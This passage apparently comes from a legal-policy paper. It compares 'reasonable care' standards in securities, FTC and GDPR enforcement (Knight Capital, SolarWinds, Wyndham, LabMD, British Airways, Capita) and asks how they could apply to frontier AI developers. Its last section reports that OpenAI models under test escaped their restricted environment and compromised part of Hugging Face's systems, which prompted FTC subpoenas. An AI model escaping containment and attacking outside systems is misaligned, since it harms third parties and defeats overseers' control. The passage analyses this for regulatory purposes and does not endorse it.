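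The SEC has retreated more clearly over "cash sweeps", in which advisers move clients' idle cash into accounts that pay interest. InvestmentNews' *LPL ducks cash sweep penalty from SEC* reports that in January 2025, just before the change of administration, the SEC fined Wells Fargo's advisory business $35 million and Merrill Lynch $25 million. Their clients had been earning almost 4 percentage points less than other cash programs paid. The SEC brought the cases under the compliance rule, saying the firms lacked reasonably designed policies for considering clients' interests when choosing where to put their cash. Under Atkins, it dropped a similar investigation of LPL Financial, after ending one into Morgan Stanley. The Daily Upside's *Why the SEC Dropped Its Cash Sweep Investigation into LPL* links the decision to a more business-friendly, deregulatory agenda.

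The facts may have been more favorable to LPL than to Wells Fargo and Merrill Lynch, and agencies seldom explain why they close an investigation. But the wording of the compliance rule did not change between January 2025 and the LPL decision. Because there is so little case law on what "reasonably designed" requires, a new chairman can enforce the phrase much less strictly without amending the rule or persuading a court.

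## Controls over automated systems: Knight Capital and SolarWinds

The SEC has also applied the "reasonably designed" standard to software that acts too fast for people to supervise. Its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that can send orders directly to a stock exchange. Like the compliance rule for investment advisers, it leaves the details to each firm, but it specifies several things a firm's controls must do. This made it much easier for the SEC to explain what a broker had lacked when its trading system failed.

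### Stopping the order before it reaches the market

By 2010 a trading program could place more than 1,000 orders a second. Many brokers let hedge funds and other customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's own identification code, and some applied no checks, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that keeps repeating an order for 300 shares at $20. Each order would commit $6,000. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program could enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

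The rule requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to manage the financial, regulatory and "other risks" of market access. In particular, the controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject duplicate orders and apparent mistakes, such as orders with an implausible price or size. The SEC gave the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. It added that trading systems sometimes malfunction, so the controls should detect malfunctions and block the resulting orders.

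These checks must be automatic and must run before the order reaches the exchange. One commenter wanted brokers to count only completed trades, which would have stopped a customer only after its trades had passed the limit. The SEC refused because losses can build up too fast. It let brokers discount orders that were unlikely to result in a trade, provided they kept checking the accuracy of the model they used. Later, in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff rejected systems that let an excessive order through and then immediately tried to cancel it. Staff answers are not rules, but this one follows almost directly from the word "prevent".

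The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can buy the software, but only the broker may decide to change the settings, and the vendor must be independent of the customers whose orders the software checks. Commenters objected that a sophisticated customer's controls might be just as good, and one warned that the delay from an independent check could destroy some firms' business. The SEC answered that such a customer would in effect be policing itself. A broker may not take a vendor's word that its product works, even if the vendor is an exchange. The one exception to exclusive control is that a broker may assign some regulatory checks, though not the financial limits, to another broker that knows the end customer better. The first broker stays responsible for the result.

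At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Some commenters wanted a risk or compliance officer to certify instead. The SEC insisted on the chief executive or an equivalent officer, partly to make business and compliance staff deal with each other. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, treats periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certification.

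Cost estimates varied widely. The SEC estimated that a broker with two connections to each of two markets could buy the technology for $96,000 a year. One commenter put the cost of outside services at more than $1 million a year, and another at more than $2 million. The SEC replied that most brokers already complied or nearly did, and Knight Capital believed it was one of them.

### Limits that a firm sets and must justify

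The market access rule requires limits but does not specify how high they should be. A broker serving small investors needs different limits from one serving high-frequency traders. Commenters generally supported the words "reasonably designed", but a few complained about a requirement to set finer limits, for example by industry or by individual stock, "where appropriate". They thought this requirement was vague, and one feared that the SEC could penalize a firm for not going into enough detail. The SEC kept the wording. It expected a broker to study the customer's finances and trading patterns, record its decision, and adjust the limit when circumstances changed.

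The SEC staff said in its 2014 answers that choosing a dollar amount takes "reasonable business judgment", but that the broker should be prepared to show why it chose that amount, how the amount meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it checks that the limit is still appropriate. When orders hit the limit, the broker may raise it, but only under its supervisory procedures and with a documented reason. California's law does not require frontier developers to justify their capability thresholds in this way.

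Merrill Lynch had limits but still broke the rule. The SEC (2016) said the firm would pay $12.5 million to settle charges that it had set its limits so high that they did not work. Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal about 63 days of normal trading. Other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut these to 50,000 after the investigation began. *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a post on the SEC Actions blog, reports that senior managers of the business units chose many of the limits.

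Merrill's faulty orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. American Banker's *B of A Fined by SEC on Risk Controls at Merrill Unit* reports that two stocks briefly fell 99 percent and that the SEC faulted Merrill for not re-examining its controls "despite multiple red flags".

The SEC could tell that Merrill's limits were too high without working out the ideal limit, because it could compare them with daily trading volume. Merrill was also willing to cut one limit by a factor of 500, which suggests that its business had not needed the old one. A limit of twice the normal daily volume would have been much harder to judge. A regulator reviewing a developer's threshold on a bioweapons test would often face a similarly hard case, without a comparison as convenient as trading volume.

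### August 1, 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, called SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other markets. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case, traces the failure to a decision made nine years before it. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had used a count of the shares traded to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. Power Peg would no longer have stopped when a parent order was complete, but this had no effect while the feature was out of use.

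In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. It wrote new router code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, an order setting that had once switched on Power Peg. From July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

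When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded those completions but did not send them to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares short. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the volume, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

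Knight had a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. Technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers start running Power Peg as well.

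Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about 2.6 percent of what the error had already cost it, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The risk of such a loss gave Knight a far stronger financial reason than any fine to prevent the error, yet it still lacked fairly basic controls. This is some evidence against relying on a company's self-interest to keep its automated systems safe.

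### What Knight could have known beforehand

The precaution that would have prevented an accident is easy to name afterward, so a fair test of reasonable design is what a competent firm would have had in place before it knew how the failure would happen. Some of the controls that the SEC found missing at Knight meet this test much better than others.

| Control that Knight lacked | What Knight had | Could Knight have named it in advance? |
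|---|---|---|
| An automatic block at a firm-wide capital limit | A screen that showed positions after trades and relied on staff to notice | Yes, because the rule expressly requires it |
| A check on orders as they left the router | Checks at earlier points, and a price cap that did not cover these orders | Yes, because the rule requires blocks on erroneous and duplicate orders |
| A procedure for halting the router when its output was abnormal | Automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group | Yes, because the 2010 release warned of malfunctions |
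| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | Technicians working out a response during live trading | Yes in general terms, though the rule does not mention it |
| A second person to check new code on the router | Written code procedures in other groups | Yes, from ordinary software practice |
| A protocol for retesting unused code | Nothing in writing | Partly: retesting after a change is ordinary practice, but this particular danger was hard to see |
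| Use of the rejection emails in monitoring | Emails that staff generally ignored | Mostly afterward |
| A complete written description of its controls | Incomplete and partly inaccurate drafts | Yes, because the rule expressly requires it |
| Reviews of whether its controls were sufficient | Reviews that mostly covered existing controls | Yes, because the rule expressly requires it |
| A valid certificate from the chief executive | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply | Yes, because the rule expressly requires it |

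Knight's clearest failure was the lack of an automatic capital limit. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to a system that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. The tool also lagged when trading was heavy. In 2010 the SEC had refused to let brokers rely on this kind of post-trade monitoring. An automatic limit would have reduced Knight's loss whatever had gone wrong in the software, without anyone having to foresee the missed server or the old counter.

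Knight's best defense was probably that it checked orders before they reached the router, but those checks could not catch an error that began inside the router. The SEC had also said before the loss, in its 2010 release, that the rule required controls "immediately before submission" to the exchange.

The SEC is less convincing about the emails. It wrote that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the whole event, which is true, but Knight would have had to know which messages mattered. The SEC's point about a second technician is stronger, because other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code, so the firm knew they were useful, and the router was one of its main connections to the market.

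Knight's own reviews had missed these gaps. Before the rule took effect, compliance, business and technology staff concluded that the firm complied, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some of the written review procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to identify them.

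Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk kept using test data from a weekend exercise when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, the firm did not broadly consider whether it had enough controls against erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause.

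The chief executive's certificate was defective because it said that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. He had not noticed this drafting mistake. More worryingly, he and the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for him believed the controls complied. Certification makes a senior person answerable, but at Knight it added little to the weak reviews it relied on.

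In the SEC's view, Knight had been violating the rule since July 2011, more than a year before the loss. The agency could in principle have brought the same case before anyone had lost anything through the router, but it acted after the loss. The settlement required Knight to pay an independent consultant to judge whether its software development and risk controls were adequate.

### SolarWinds and "reasonable assurances"

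The SEC had no equivalent of the market access rule to use against SolarWinds, which makes network management software for businesses and government agencies. In December 2020 SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion product, which as many as 18,000 customers may have installed. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* (2023) announced charges of fraud and internal control failures against the company and its chief information security officer. The SEC alleged that they had known of serious weaknesses in the company's security.

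For one of the control charges, the SEC relied on section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act. Congress added this provision in 1977, after investigations had found companies paying foreign bribes from hidden funds. A public company must have "internal accounting controls" that give "reasonable assurances" on four points:

- transactions have management's authorization;
- the company records them well enough to prepare proper financial statements and account for its assets;
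- people get access to assets only as management has authorized;
- the company compares its records with its actual assets at reasonable intervals and deals with any differences.

The act defines reasonable assurances as the degree of assurance that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs", which is close to the ordinary idea of reasonable care.

The SEC based its argument on the third point. SolarWinds's source code, databases and products were among its most important assets, and weak passwords and loose permissions could let unauthorized people reach them. The SEC therefore argued that poor cybersecurity was a failure of internal accounting controls.

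Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan rejected the argument on July 18, 2024. He read "accounting" as limiting the whole provision to financial accounting controls, meaning those a company uses to record transactions accurately and track its assets in its books. The other points on the list fit that reading. He also reasoned that if any safeguard for a valuable asset counted as an accounting control, the SEC could regulate a company's choice of padlocks for its storage sheds or its background checks on night guards.

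A month before the ruling, the printing company R.R. Donnelley agreed to pay about $2.1 million to settle charges that relied partly on the same theory. Engelmayer's opinion weakened any argument that the settlement showed the accounting provision covered cybersecurity.

In this part of the case, Engelmayer did not have to decide whether SolarWinds's security was reasonable by the standard of a prudent official, because the duty did not cover cybersecurity. The market access rule does not mention installing code, but it covers the "other risks" of market access and gives operational risks as an example, and Knight's failure easily fits those words. A legislature can leave the choice of controls open if it is clear about the risks they must address. If it wants a frontier developer to protect its model weights from theft, or to control the risks of using its models internally, it should name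 those risks in the duty, because a regulator that tries to extend an older provision to cover them may lose, as the SEC did.

Engelmayer also dismissed a claim about SolarWinds's procedures for deciding which security incidents to disclose to investors. The company had a system for grading incidents and sending serious ones to senior managers. The SEC alleged that staff had graded two incidents too low. Engelmayer held that such errors were not enough to show that the system itself was deficient.

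### The security statement that SolarWinds published

The main claims to survive concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds's website. In it, the company told customers that it limited employees' access to what their jobs required and enforced strong passwords. The SEC alleged that many employees had administrator rights they did not need, and that one password was "solarwinds123". It also cited a 2018 internal presentation in which Brown, the security chief, described the company's critical assets as very vulnerable. Engelmayer let the fraud claims over the statement proceed against both the company and Brown. Because he had to assume at that stage that the SEC's allegations were true, his ruling was not a finding that either had committed fraud.

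Fraud law could address SolarWinds's weak security, including its passwords, only because the company had described that security in specific terms in its Security Statement. Engelmayer dismissed the claims over vaguer praise of the company's security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts. For its main fraud charge, the SEC also had to prove intent or recklessness, which it had not needed to do against Knight. A cautious company might respond by improving its safeguards, but publishing less about them would be cheaper. The state AI laws only partly prevent companies from publishing less, because a large developer can still write its mandatory framework in general terms that are hard to prove false.

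The fraud claim never went to trial. In July 2025 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, and on November 20 they filed a joint agreement to dismiss the case. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision to dismiss as an exercise of the agency's discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Because the dismissal was with prejudice, the SEC cannot bring the same claims again, and its case will never produce a ruling on whether the Security Statement was false. Engelmayer's reading of the accounting provision stands, though other courts do not have to follow it.

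## How data protection law judges security measures after a breach

Data protection law directly imposes the duty of good cybersecurity that the SEC could not derive from an accounting provision. In the United States, the main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and since 2005 the FTC has brought cases treating unreasonably weak data security as unfair. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security "appropriate to the risk". Both laws leave the choice of safeguards to the company. Most of the leading cases arose after someone had stolen or exposed the data.

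### When weak security is unfair

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- it causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Congress took 80 years to arrive at this test. In 1914 it deliberately left "unfair" undefined. As Judge Thomas Ambro recounts in the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a Senate committee thought that if it listed 20 unfair practices, businesses would invent others. By 1978 the FTC was using this freedom to propose a ban on all advertising aimed at children, partly because it considered such advertising immoral. Congress refused to fund the agency, which shut down for several days, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade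 Commission* (2018). In 1980 the FTC told two senators that it would concentrate on injury to consumers and drop immorality as a separate ground for calling a practice unfair, and in 1994 Congress wrote the three conditions into the act.

For data security, the conditions amount to a test of reasonableness. A hotel guest cannot inspect the hotel's servers, so the second condition is usually easy to meet. The third requires comparing the harm that better security would have prevented with what that security would have cost, since customers ultimately pay for security too. The Third Circuit described this as a cost-benefit analysis that includes the probability and size of the harm.

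### Wyndham's argument about fair notice

Wyndham licensed its brand to about 90 independently owned hotels and connected their computer systems to its own network. Hackers broke in three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card data from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. At one hotel, the user ID and password for remote access were both "micros", part of the system developer's name. In the second attack, the hackers reused malware from the first, and Wyndham noticed the attack only after two months, when customers complained of fraudulent charges.

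The FTC sued in 2012, and Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the unfairness claim. The Constitution bars the government from punishing people under a law that gives them no fair warning of what it prohibits, and the FTC had never issued a rule specifying which security measures section 5 required. Wyndham therefore argued, among other things, that it was entitled to know the agency's requirements with "ascertainable certainty".

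Courts had demanded that degree of certainty when an agency wanted them to defer to its own reading of a law. But Wyndham had repeatedly argued that the courts owed the FTC no deference here. The Third Circuit proceeded on that basis and held that, if judges were to interpret section 5 themselves, Wyndham needed fair notice only of what the statute meant, as with any other civil law. A civil law that regulates business fails that test only if it is so vague that it sets no standard at all. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended most deference to agencies' readings of statutes, so this more lenient test probably applies in more cases now.

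The judges accepted that section 5 would produce borderline cases but held that companies have no right to a law precise enough to eliminate them. Wyndham's case was not borderline. The FTC alleged that the company had used no firewall at critical points in its network and no encryption for certain customer files. The court wrote that after the second attack it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a judge might find such security inadequate.

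A 2007 FTC guidebook had also recommended firewalls, strong passwords and encryption, and the agency had accused a payment processor, CardSystems, of failings that closely matched Wyndham's. The court thought these materials could have helped Wyndham see the danger. It gave less weight to the FTC's settlement orders, because the companies involved admitted no violation and each order mostly set future requirements for one company. When the judges asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to read its complaints and settlements for guidance, its lawyer could not give an example.

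Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next regulate the locks on hotel room doors, an argument the Third Circuit called alarmist. Judge Engelmayer raised a similar worry about padlocks in the SolarWinds case, but Section 5, unlike the accounting provision at issue there, covers any business practice that meets its conditions.

*Wyndham* is good support for the view that a legislature can impose a general duty of reasonable care on businesses. But Wyndham's concessions about deference and the crude failings the FTC alleged limit the case's weight. The company settled in December 2015, so no court decided whether its security had been unreasonable.

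### LabMD and the shared folder

LabMD was a small medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In 2005 someone, probably its billing manager, broke company policy by installing the file-sharing program LimeWire on the manager's computer. People mostly used LimeWire for music, but the manager had set it to share her whole documents folder. Between July 2007 and May 2008 the folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. Two to five million users were on the same network at any given time.

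In February 2008 the data security company Tiversa found and downloaded the file. It then offered to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading and that others were searching for it. LabMD removed LimeWire and turned down the offer. The following year Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file. The only other person known to have received a copy was a Dartmouth professor studying data security in healthcare, who did not pass it on.

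The FTC's 2013 complaint went well beyond LimeWire. The FTC alleged that LabMD had no comprehensive security program, did not test its network for weaknesses, trained its staff poorly, let employees see personal data they did not need, and ran operating systems that their makers no longer supported. An administrative law judge at the agency dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not proved that anyone had suffered substantial injury or was likely to. The commissioners reversed him in 2016, holding that the disclosure was itself an injury to privacy and that exposing the file on LimeWire had been likely to cause more harm.

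By then LabMD had stopped operating but still held patient data. The FTC ordered it to establish and maintain a comprehensive security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards suited to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data. The order would last until at least 2036. LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

### Why the court would not enforce "reasonably designed"

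Judge Gerald Tjoflat wrote for the Eleventh Circuit that an unfair practice must offend some well-established legal policy as well as injure consumers, and he identified the policy here as the law of negligence. He assumed, without ruling on the finding of unfairness, that LabMD had negligently failed to maintain reasonable security and so violated section 5. The court overturned the order anyway because the order did not prohibit any specific practice.

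Tjoflat explained the problem by imagining an attempt to enforce the order. The FTC would return to court and argue that LabMD's new program was unreasonable because it lacked some measure, x. LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable program does not need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert would disagree. The judge would have no basis in the order for deciding which expert was right, so the FTC could not provide the clear and convincing evidence of a violation needed to hold LabMD in contempt of court.

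The judge could side with the FTC and tell LabMD to adopt measure x. But she would be rewriting the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it. The FTC might later demand measure y, and then z, until the court was in effect managing the company's security. Tjoflat added that heavy penalties for disobeying such a vague command could violate the company's right to due process.

In his view, a narrower order would have been enforceable. If the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs. That order would have been clear, but LabMD could have kept its outdated operating systems and untrained staff. The FTC argued that the LimeWire problem had come from general neglect, which the narrower order would not have addressed.

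### An order is different from a statute

In *LabMD*, the court assumed that inadequate security violated section 5 and objected only to repeating the general "reasonably designed" standard in an order against one company. It did not rule that the standard itself is too vague to enforce.

The important distinction is between an order and a general law, not between contempt and fines. The FTC can seek a civil penalty from a company that disobeys one of its orders, at that time up to $41,484 for each violation or each day of a continuing one. The Eleventh Circuit required orders to be equally specific whether the agency sought penalties or contempt. It is reasonable to expect more detail from an order than from a general law, because an agency issues an order after investigating a single company, when it should know what went wrong, while a legislature writes for companies and technologies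 it has not seen.

The imagined hearing would also go differently in a lawsuit under a statute. A judge or jury would hear both experts and decide whether the company's past conduct had been reasonable, normally on the civil standard of more likely than not. The court would not have to supervise the company afterward. Juries in negligence cases routinely choose between experts, so disagreement between experts does not make a standard unenforceable.

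The reasoning could still be used to challenge an AI statute with large penalties. Tjoflat relied partly on cases about fair notice of civil penalties in general, and he cited Justice Neil Gorsuch's suggestion that a more severe penalty calls for clearer notice. The Third Circuit similarly noted that a civil law with "quasi-criminal" penalties might face stricter review, and it did not yet know what remedy Wyndham faced. The FTC usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first violation of section 5, unless the company broke a more specific rule or knowingly did what the agency had already held to be unfair. So neither case settles whether a state could fine a frontier developer $1 million for failing to take reasonable care. A state probably could if the failure was as basic as Wyndham's. A developer with a defensible program would have a better argument that it lacked fair notice, particularly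 in the first case under a new law.

*LabMD* is more directly relevant to the remedy. An attorney general who proved that a developer's safeguards were unreasonable should ask the court to order the specific safeguards that were missing, such as a test before the developer uses a new model internally or a limit on who can copy its weights. It would be unwise to ask only for an order to maintain reasonable safeguards.

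### The FTC's later orders

Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the FTC's existing data security settlements contained wording similar to the LabMD order's, and suggested that the agency might have to tailor future orders to the deficiencies it found. The decision binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but the FTC could not safely ignore it, because a company that does business nationwide can generally challenge an FTC order in the Eleventh Circuit.

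In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote that the agency had made its orders more specific, citing *LabMD* as one reason. A 2019 order against DealerBuilt, which makes software for car dealers, required yearly staff training, access controls, monitoring for security incidents, prompt software updates and encryption. The new orders also required more of the outside assessors who check compliance, and required a senior officer to certify compliance each year.

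The FTC took the same approach in its order against GoDaddy, a large web-hosting company. The agency alleged that GoDaddy had suffered several breaches between 2019 and 2022 after failing to track its equipment and software updates, adequately monitor security events, and separate its shared hosting service from less secure systems. The order, which became final in May 2025, still requires a comprehensive security program, but it also names particular controls, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and requires an independent assessment every two years.

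These orders came from settlements, so no court has decided whether they are specific enough to satisfy the Eleventh Circuit. FTC security orders also commonly last 20 years, and a detailed list of controls that is sensible in the first year may be badly out of date by the tenth. For an AI developer, this could happen much sooner. An order that named a dangerous-capability test, for instance, would need a procedure for replacing the test.

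### What "appropriate" means in Europe

Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate technical and organizational measures from any "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use personal data, and from companies that handle the data on its behalf. Several factors determine what is appropriate:

- the state of the art;
- the cost of the measures;
- the nature, scope, context and purposes of the data use;
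- the likelihood and severity of the risk to people.

The article also lists measures to consider, including encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of whether the security works. Following an approved code of conduct can count as evidence of compliance but is not a safe harbor.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted these words in a case about Bulgaria's tax agency. In July 2019 the media reported that hackers had broken into the agency's systems and published personal data online. The breach affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred sued. One of them, whom the court calls VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) for her fear that criminals might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. A Sofia court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was deficient. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative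 Court then asked the CJEU how judges should decide such claims. *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024), a note in a European data protection journal, describes the answer as the CJEU's first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements.

In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the CJEU held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires organizations to reduce the risk of breaches, not to eliminate it. The court also noted that a controller must be able to demonstrate that its measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if every breach proved the opposite. The ruling gives some protection against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened.

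National courts must then examine the measures in two steps. They first identify the risks of a breach in the particular case, including their likelihood and severity, and then consider whether the measures were appropriate to those risks. The controller has some discretion in choosing the measures, but the court must look beyond how the controller meant to comply and examine what the measures contained, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice. A court that applied this approach to a frontier AI framework would need evidence from inside the company, because the published document mainly describes what the developer intends.

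The judgment's most useful point for AI law is that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. The CJEU based this on the GDPR's principle of accountability, which requires controllers to demonstrate compliance. It reasoned that the right to compensation would be much weaker if people like VB had to prove what was wrong with a computer system they had never seen. Under the European rule, the company would have lost the hearing that Judge Tjoflat imagined, in which the FTC lost because the two experts were equally convincing.

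An outsider suing a frontier developer would be in much the same position as VB, because the developer holds the test results, the security logs and the internal arguments about whether to release a model. A fair objection is that proving good security is expensive, and a small company could lose a case because it lacked the paperwork. This objection is weaker for a large frontier developer, which has to document its risk assessments anyway. It is stronger when the state seeks a punishment. The CJEU described its rule as general but applied it to a claim for compensation, and an American court would be much less willing to make a defendant disprove a violation that carries a heavy penalty.

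The Bulgarian court also asked whether an expert report was necessary and sufficient proof. The CJEU answered that a report is not always necessary or always sufficient. It may be unnecessary if, for example, an independent public authority has recently reviewed the measures. And a judge cannot treat an expert's approval as decisive, because the claimant has a right to the court's own objective assessment. On this reasoning, a favorable report from the yearly auditor in Illinois would be evidence of adequate safeguards but would not decide the question.

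A controller cannot escape liability merely because criminals carried out the attack. It must show that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In its press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), the CJEU also highlighted its ruling that fear of misuse can itself be damage for which a person may claim compensation. The court left the Bulgarian courts to decide whether the tax agency's security had been appropriate.

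### British Airways and Capita

Regulators can also fine organizations under Article 32. Two of the best-documented decisions come from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Britain kept the article's wording when it left the EU, but the 2023 judgment does not bind British courts.

In October 2020 the ICO fined British Airways £20 million, down from a proposed £183 million, over an attack two years earlier that exposed the data of more than 400,000 people. The attackers entered through a supplier's login that did not require multi-factor authentication. The airline did not detect them for more than two months and learned of the attack from an outsider. The ICO found that the airline could have limited users' access to what their jobs required, tested its systems more rigorously, and protected accounts with multi-factor authentication. On cost, which is a factor under Article 32,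 it found that none of these measures would have been excessively costly or difficult, and that some of the tools were already available in software the airline used.

In October 2025 the ICO ruled against Capita, an outsourcing company that administers pensions. In March 2023 an employee had accidentally downloaded a malicious file. An alarm went off within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the computer, against its own target of one hour. The attackers obtained administrator rights, moved through the network and copied nearly a terabyte of data on 6.6 million people. The ICO found that the team handling alerts was understaffed and had been missing its targets for months. Capita had also received at least three warnings about its administrator accounts but had not fixed the problem. The ICO initially proposed a penalty of £45 million, and Capita later agreed to pay £14 million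 and not to appeal.

Much of the case against Capita compared its conduct with its own standards. Capita had set a target of one hour for responding to an alarm and took more than two days, so the ICO did not need to decide how quickly firms in general should respond. The repeated warnings were the kind of red flags that the SEC cites against supervisors. Similar failings appear in the American cases.

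| Failing | Wyndham (FTC's allegations) | LabMD (FTC's allegations) | British Airways (ICO's findings) | Capita (ICO's findings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much access | No firewalls between hotels, the company network and the internet | Staff could see data they did not need | Users had wider access than their jobs required | Weak separation of administrator accounts |
| Weak logins | Default and easily guessed passwords | No common measures such as two-factor authentication | No multi-factor authentication on the supplier's login | Not a main finding |
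| Too little testing | Not a main allegation | No tests for network weaknesses | Testing not rigorous enough | Tests only when a system first went into use |
| Slow detection or response | Two months to notice the second attack | LimeWire undetected | More than two months, then told by an outsider | 58 hours to isolate one computer |
| Known problems left alone | No monitoring for malware from the first attack | Unsupported operating systems | Not a main finding | At least three warnings |

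Each of these failings was a departure from common practice, or from what the company itself knew or had promised, so regulators did not have to settle a difficult technical question. A general duty can therefore be useful even when experts disagree about the best available protection. But although Article 32 and section 5 both apply before anything goes wrong, regulators investigated all four companies after someone outside had obtained their data. The cases therefore provide much less guidance on a company with mediocre security and no breach, which is closer to the position of a developer whose safeguards against a catastrophe have never faced a real attempt to cause one.

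### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

Section 5 is also the basis for the most prominent federal investigation of frontier developers. On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks (Walker 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The companies' models had caused several incidents. OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing escaped their restricted environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

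On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). These demands are a way to gather evidence before possible litigation, not findings that either company broke the law.

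The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices because Congress has given it no special authority over frontier AI. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it is interested in deception, which it would assess by comparing what the companies told the public with what they knew. An unfairness case would have to meet the three conditions. The second looks easy to meet, because the owner of a website that a model hacked during testing could hardly have avoided the attack. The first may be harder, because the FTC would have to identify a substantial injury to consumers, and an attack on another technology company does not obviously cause one.

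Catastrophic risk fits the first condition even less well. The act covers practices "likely" to cause substantial injury, but a developer's carelessness might create only a small chance of an enormous disaster. In *LabMD* the FTC's commissioners argued that a practice could be unfair even if injury was improbable, provided the potential injury was large enough. When the Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order in 2016, the judges doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. The court did not return to the point in its final decision in 2018. A legislature concerned about rare disasters would do better to prohibit unreasonable risk explicitly than to rely on section 5.

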